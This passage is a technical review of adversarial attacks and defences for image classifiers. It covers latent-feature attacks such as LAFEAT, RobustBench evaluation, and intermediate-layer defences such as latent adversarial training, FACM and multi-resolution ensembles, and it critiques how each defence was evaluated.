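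These results also change the control a new LAFEAT study would need. Reusing an output loss from 2021 could make the head look more useful than it is, so the study should test the head alongside the best current output loss. This is possible because LAFEAT's mixture of logits works with any loss that takes logits as input.

### Current practice on RobustBench

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains RobustBench's standard tool. However, RobustBench's maintainers treat it as a complement to adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. They invite outside results, especially for models where AutoAttack's checks suggest that it overestimates robust accuracy. The leaderboard has separate columns for AutoAttack's result, the best known robust accuracy and a flag for potentially unreliable evaluations.

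The benchmark limits the need for adaptive attacks by restricting the defences it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues argue that a standard attack is usually enough to estimate the robustness of such models accurately.

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy by more than two percentage points. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A version of the same network with MeanSparse, an added component that suppresses small variations in the hidden features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An adaptive attack that replaced the component's gradient with a usable approximation lowered this to 73.10%, so the model ranks second. This 2.18-point drop is about twenty times LAFEAT's usual gain over AutoAttack.

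MeanSparse modifies hidden layers, so an evaluator testing it with a latent-feature attack would still need the same approximation for any MeanSparse components before the auxiliary head. The head bypasses only what comes after it.

Designing an adaptive attack does not guarantee a sound evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. A failed LAFEAT run therefore does not prove that a network is robust, even when the evaluator has searched every layer.

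There is little sign that evaluators routinely use latent-feature attacks today. The LAFEAT team did publish a successor, LAFIT, in 2024, and Guo and colleagues still called LAFEAT a significant breakthrough in 2025. But RobustBench's model list gives TRADES a robust accuracy of 53.08%, the AutoAttack result, although LAFEAT and A³ have both produced lower figures. Its downloadable CIFAR-10 collection contains none of the seven specialised defences, so training a head is unlikely to help much against a model from there.

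For such a model, running the full AutoAttack followed by A³ is a better use of computation. Auxiliary classifiers are worth training when the defence alters the loss or the later layers in an unusual way, when Square Attack succeeds on images where the gradient attacks fail, or when cross-entropy and the DLR loss give very different results. In those cases, a pooled linear head on the penultimate block takes little time to train, and comparing the attack with an otherwise identical run at $\beta=0$ shows whether the head helped.

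## Defending the intermediate layers

Defenders can train a network's hidden layers to resist attacks, or keep auxiliary classifiers in the deployed model to correct or outvote its output. Researchers have reported large gains from both approaches, but how much of each gain remains depends on the attack used to test the defense.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify perturbed images correctly. In 2019, Kumari, Singh and colleagues tested whether it also protects the hidden layers. For *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, they cut a trained network in two at layer $l$ and attacked the later part directly, changing the latent features instead of the image. The later part serves as the classifier, so this test needs no auxiliary head. They set the budget for the features in proportion to how far ordinary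 adversarial images move them:

$$\epsilon_l\;\propto\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\big\|z^{(l)}(\hat x)-z^{(l)}(x)\big\|_\infty$$

The later parts were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an attack on the image. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered in the last few layers. The team concluded that the latent layers of robust models are still fragile.

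That conclusion is doubtful, because the attack on the features has much more freedom than an attack on the image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures only the largest change. Suppose an adversarial image moves one of a layer's 10,000 features by 0.5 and the rest by 0.05. If $\epsilon_l$ is 0.5, the feature attack can move all 10,000 by 0.5, making the total change about ten times as large. Many of the resulting feature combinations may be impossible to produce with any image inside the pixel budget.

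The team's own Latent Attack partly supports this doubt. It finds a harmful change to the features, searches for an image within the budget whose features match, and repeats. If harmful features were easy to reach, this attack should easily beat PGD. On CIFAR-10 it left 47.46% robust accuracy, compared with 47.41% for ten steps of PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it left 22.87%, compared with 23.01%. It beat PGD by more on MNIST, leaving 90.78% compared with 92.52%. It also worked best at the first or second of the sampled layers, where attacking the features is similar to attacking the pixels.

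Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) uses the same feature perturbations for defence. It fine-tunes an adversarially trained model for a few epochs on a weighted sum of two losses, one for perturbed images and one for perturbed features. The table compares LAT with the same amount of further adversarial training on images alone. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and all figures are percentages.

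| Data set | Robust, images only | Robust, LAT | Clean, images only | Clean, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 53.04 | 87.27 | 87.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 26.41 | 60.38 | 60.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52 | 59.97 | 91.88 | 91.65 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 16.04 | 20.11 | 91.83 | 89.86 |
| MNIST | 92.92 | 93.31 | 98.40 | 98.38 |

Random noise on the features did not have this effect and left CIFAR-10 at 46.41%, so the direction of the perturbation matters. Choosing one of four layers at random for each training step worked about as well as always using the best layer, so a defender could avoid searching for the best one.

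The method worked best with its weight, $\omega$, set to 0.2. The pseudocode applies this weight to the image loss, but the discussion of the experiments can be read as applying it to the feature loss, so anyone repeating the method should try both.

LAT could improve robustness even if the argument that motivated it is weak, since perturbing the features may be a good way to regularise the later layers. The larger concern is how robustness was measured. Kumari and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, but their results predate AutoAttack, which often gives robust accuracy several points lower than PGD does. The gain on CIFAR-10 was nearly seven points, so some of it would probably remain under a stronger attack.

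### LAFEAT's adversarially trained heads

Yu and colleagues tried a defence that looks more like their attack. They trained two wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary seven-step PGD adversarial training. In one of them, they also attached heads to the residual blocks and trained them adversarially along with the output. Unlike in a LAFEAT attack, training these heads can change the weights of the layers beneath them. The figures below are accuracies in per cent.

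| Adversarial training on | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | LAFEAT without latent features | LAFEAT with latent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 79.56 | 47.06 | 41.21 | 41.05 |
| Output and heads | 83.53 | 47.17 | 41.50 | 41.26 |

The team took this as evidence that more robust latent features make the whole model more robust, even against attacks that don't use them. But the gain under the strongest attack is 0.21 points, or 21 images out of 10,000. If two equally robust models gave different results on 500 images, chance would typically make their totals differ by about 22. Retraining the same model with a new random seed could also easily cause a difference this large.

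Training the heads did not remove the advantage of attacking through them. Using latent features in the attack lowered accuracy by a further 0.16 points on the ordinary model and 0.24 points on the defended one.

The rise of almost four points in clean accuracy is far too large to be sampling noise in the test images, but it might come from an unusually poor baseline. Kumari and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 87.25% clean accuracy before LAT, nearly eight points more than the baseline here. The extra heads may also have improved training for reasons mostly unrelated to attacks. Heads trained only on clean images would be a good control, and each version would need several training runs. Because the experiment compares only one pair of models, it is a reason to try adversarially trained heads but very weak evidence that they improve robustness.

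### Tighter clusters in the hidden layers

In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (2023), Jin, Zhang and colleagues investigated why LAFEAT beats PGD on adversarially trained networks. They averaged the features of each class's training images at every layer, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. (The printed formula selects the farthest one, clearly by mistake.) This method amounts to an auxiliary classifier that needs no gradient training.

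On clean images, the accuracy of this classifier rose with depth until it matched the network's own. Under PGD, the two accuracies also matched in the deep layers. Under LAFEAT, they differed even there. The features stayed closer to the right class averages, but the network made more mistakes. LAFEAT also moved the features less than PGD did. Jin and colleagues inferred that LAFEAT's perturbations lie in a region that adversarial training never covers.

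A simpler explanation is that LAFEAT stops at the first misclassification, while ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss for all 100 steps. Images that have only just crossed the decision boundary should have moved less and still resemble their original class. Running PGD with the same stopping rule would show how much of the difference comes from the latent features.

The team's defence, sufficient adversarial training (SAT), changes both halves of adversarial training. When it generates a perturbation $r$, it looks for one that raises the output loss without moving the features much:

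$$\max_{r}\;L(f(x+r),y)-\frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\big\|z^{(l)}(x+r)-z^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2$$

The sum covers $n$ layers in the last residual block. The weight $\Lambda$ is random, so training includes some perturbations close to PGD's and others that move the features less. When SAT updates the network, it adds a term that penalises the spread of each class's features around their average.

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without and with SAT. The last column compares the lower of the two attack results in each case, because that is the tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy.

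| Network and base method | AutoAttack (%) | LAFEAT (%) | Gain in the lower result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 38.02 → 42.52 | 37.05 → 43.08 | 5.47 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 43.38 → 43.69 | 42.02 → 45.35 | 1.67 |
| ResNet-18, weight perturbation | 47.36 → 47.64 | 46.14 → 48.95 | 1.50 |
| Wide ResNet, PGD training | 44.24 → 44.10 | 41.71 → 43.75 | 2.04 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 47.57 → 48.28 | 45.31 → 49.35 | 2.97 |
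| Wide ResNet, weight perturbation | 50.14 → 51.44 | 48.61 → 54.70 | 2.83 |

The last model's gain of 6.09 points under LAFEAT falls to 2.83 when AutoAttack is also counted. On three of the six SAT models, LAFEAT left more images correctly classified than 100 steps of plain PGD did. Because LAFEAT's objective includes the output, this suggests that its heads or settings were poorly suited to those models. SAT may have made this attack fail without removing as many adversarial examples as the LAFEAT column implies.

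The results without SAT are odd too. LAFEAT beats AutoAttack by 1.36 and 2.26 points on the two TRADES models, whereas Yu and colleagues found a difference of 0.10 on theirs. On the ResNet-18 trained with weight perturbation, AutoAttack left 47.36% accuracy, more than the 47.07% left by PGD. The full AutoAttack should rarely be weaker than plain PGD, so an evaluator would need to rerun both attacks before attributing a particular gain to SAT.

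### Heads that correct the output

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, keep the auxiliary classifiers as part of the defended model. They claim that an adversarial image mainly damages the last layer, while the middle layers retain useful features of the original class. They call this the correction property.

FACM attaches a fully connected head to each of several intermediate layers. Another small layer combines each head's logits with the network's own to give a corrected prediction. FACM also includes autoencoders, networks meant to remove the perturbation by reconstructing the image. Another network weights all these predictors, and the model draws a few of them at random and averages their outputs.

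The team's proof of the correction property shows only that an image can fool the output while the earlier heads remain right. It gives no reason to think that an attacker who knows about the heads could not fool them as well.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, FACM was much less accurate when the attacker knew about the defence as well as the network. Its accuracy against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, fell from 77.61% to 13.41%. Against PGD with a budget of only 2/255, it fell from 11.32% to 0.61%. When the attacker knew about both the network and the defence, the head-based corrections were effective only on MNIST.

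FACM's remaining accuracy against DeepFool is also hard to interpret as robustness. DeepFool has no perturbation budget, so accuracy above zero means the attack failed to find adversarial images that certainly exist. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, and FACM's next random draw of predictors can move that boundary enough to restore the correct prediction.

Yang and colleagues also added a version without autoencoders to a network trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy against a fully informed DeepFool attack from 0.59% to 33.66%. The added heads did not improve accuracy against AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the comparison (47.2% before, 47.1% after), and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

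The correction property also appears in the method that Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* The method compares an image's features with the average for each class at every residual block. They call the resulting series of similarities a layer-wise feature path. If the image does not follow any class's path closely enough, the method treats it as adversarial and classifies it by a vote among three early and middle blocks. Otherwise it uses the network's usual prediction.

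Without adversarial training, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 4.9% to 46.1%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.24% to 80.01%. A smaller network reached 44.17% on attacked images. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 50.74% on attacked images and 78.48% on clean ones, so the trade-off looks attractive.

But the attack used 20 steps of AutoPGD on the output's cross-entropy, and the defence does not rely on the output for images it flags. The 46.1% therefore measures robustness to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Sun and colleagues also chose the voting blocks and the detection threshold using adversarial versions of the test images. Unlike an attacker, a defender who tunes on test images may only be fitting the defence to one attack.

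An adaptive attack would be easy to write. For a chosen wrong class $t$ with average features $\mu_t^{(l)}$, it could solve

$$\max_{\hat x}\;-L(f(\hat x),t)+\lambda\sum_l\cos\big(z^{(l)}(\hat x),\mu_t^{(l)}\big)$$

within the pixel budget. This pushes the output and the whole feature path toward $t$. If the similarity passes the threshold, the method accepts the network's wrong answer. If it doesn't, the attack has still been working against the blocks that vote. Nobody can say how far accuracy would fall without running it, but this is the test that the claim of inherent robustness needs.

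### Fooling one classifier or all of them

FACM's correction property seems to contradict LAFEAT, which depends on middle layers being easy to attack. *Ensemble everything everywhere* reports both results. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the output of their ResNet-152, the probability of the attacker's class rose only in the last few layers, and the earlier heads mostly still predicted the correct class. A head's accuracy fell to zero, however, when they attacked it directly.

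An adversarial example computed from the output's gradient may not fool a classifier head attached halfway through the network, but one computed from that head's own gradient does. The robustness of a defence based on many heads therefore depends on whether one small perturbation can fool enough of them at once.

A simple linear model gives an estimate of the protection to expect. Suppose every pixel affects each head's margin equally strongly, but the signs of the effects are unrelated across heads. An attack on one head then lowers its margin by $M$ and leaves the others unchanged on average. An attack on three heads can move each pixel in the direction that lowers at least two of the three margins. That direction is right for any given head on three quarters of the pixels and wrong on the rest, so each margin falls by $M/2$. Fooling all three heads therefore takes a perturbation only twice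 as large as fooling one.

With 54 unrelated heads, the same calculation gives a factor of about nine. But neighbouring layers are related, and the real heads behaved more like three groups (early, middle and late). In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests of heads on an ordinary ResNet-152, predictions from the last layer lost all robustness at about 3/255, while their way of combining the heads kept some accuracy at 5/255. This improvement is about the size the three-head model predicts, but it disappears before the standard budget of 8/255.

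### Ensemble everything everywhere

The full defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* therefore adds several other components. It gives the network four versions of each image, at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. Linear heads on the frozen network then make a prediction at each layer, and a rule called CrossMax combines them:

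1. From each head's logits, subtract that head's largest logit.
2. For each class, subtract the largest remaining value that any head gives it.
3. For each class, take the median across heads, or the third-highest value when the heads belong to one network.

For example, suppose three heads give (dog, car) logits of (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), because an attack has fooled the third. Averaging gives 1 for dog and 3.3 for car, so the third head alone decides the answer. After the subtractions, the logits are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−10, 0). The medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so the prediction is dog.

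Without adversarial training, the strongest version scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the AutoAttack variant for randomised models. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench at the time scored 42.67%. The heads account for only part of the CIFAR-10 score. The multi-resolution network alone scored 41.44%, adding heads raised this to 53.12%, and combining three such models raised it to 71.88%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images.

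The headline scores come from running the attacked images through the randomised model again. The same results list a lower accuracy after each attack. For the CIFAR-100 model with heads, the headline score was 46.29%, but only 30.08% of images had survived both attacks. Apparently, many images that fooled the model with one random draw did not fool it with another. An attack that averages its gradient over more draws should produce images that fool the model more reliably.

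CrossMax can also make the gradient misleading. For each class, its final step uses only one head's value, so the gradient contains little information about the other heads. A small change to the image may change which head that is. An attacker can avoid this problem by following the gradient of the heads' average scaled margin and using CrossMax only to check whether the image fools the model.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) evaluated the defence with attacks designed for it and concluded that it masked its gradients and was not robust. The first version of their evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero but contained a serious error: the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 budget from the previous round's image instead of the original.

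In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured accumulated changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, a pixel could have changed by 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr, who co-wrote the evaluation, acknowledged the mistake. Comparing the finished images with the originals would have revealed it.

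The corrected results still show a large fall:

| Data set | Robust accuracy before the adaptive attack (%) | Robust accuracy after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62 | 11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48 | 14 |

Fort replied that the evaluation had used a weak demonstration model. When Fort ran an adaptive attack on a ResNet-152 with heads on all 54 layers and enforced the perturbation budget, the model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a figure Fort called preliminary. This does not clearly conflict with the corrected result of 14%, because the models differ and Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 22%. A stronger attack could also lower Fort's figure. Both results are far below the 48% first reported and the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained model.

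Fort also argued that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. A lecture audience labeled a perturbed house as a road and a perturbed sea as a mountain, just as the model had. This is an interesting objection to using the 8/255 budget on such small pictures. However, the audience saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes, so we can't tell from the demonstration how many of the model's errors people would share.

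The episode supports LAFEAT's side of the apparent conflict. The heads do disagree when an attack targets the output, and combining them makes a joint attack harder. But most of the reported robustness disappeared once the attack accounted for the whole defence.

### Networks with several exits

Some networks have classifiers at intermediate layers, called early exits, to save computation. The network can stop at an early exit for an easy image and continue to the end for a harder one. These exits resemble auxiliary classifiers, except that the developer usually trains them together with the network. Because the exits share many layers, an attack on one often harms the others too.

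NEO-KD, a 2023 method, adapts adversarial training to this problem. For an attacked image, it trains each exit to match the combined predictions of neighbouring exits on the clean image. It also encourages the exits to differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes, so that a perturbation made for one exit transfers less well to the others.

A network with early exits already has classifiers at its intermediate layers, so an evaluator doesn't need to train new ones. A sound test should attack each exit separately and all of them together, then classify the resulting images using the model's real exit rule. Attacking only the last exit may miss an image that the network would misclassify at an exit several layers earlier.
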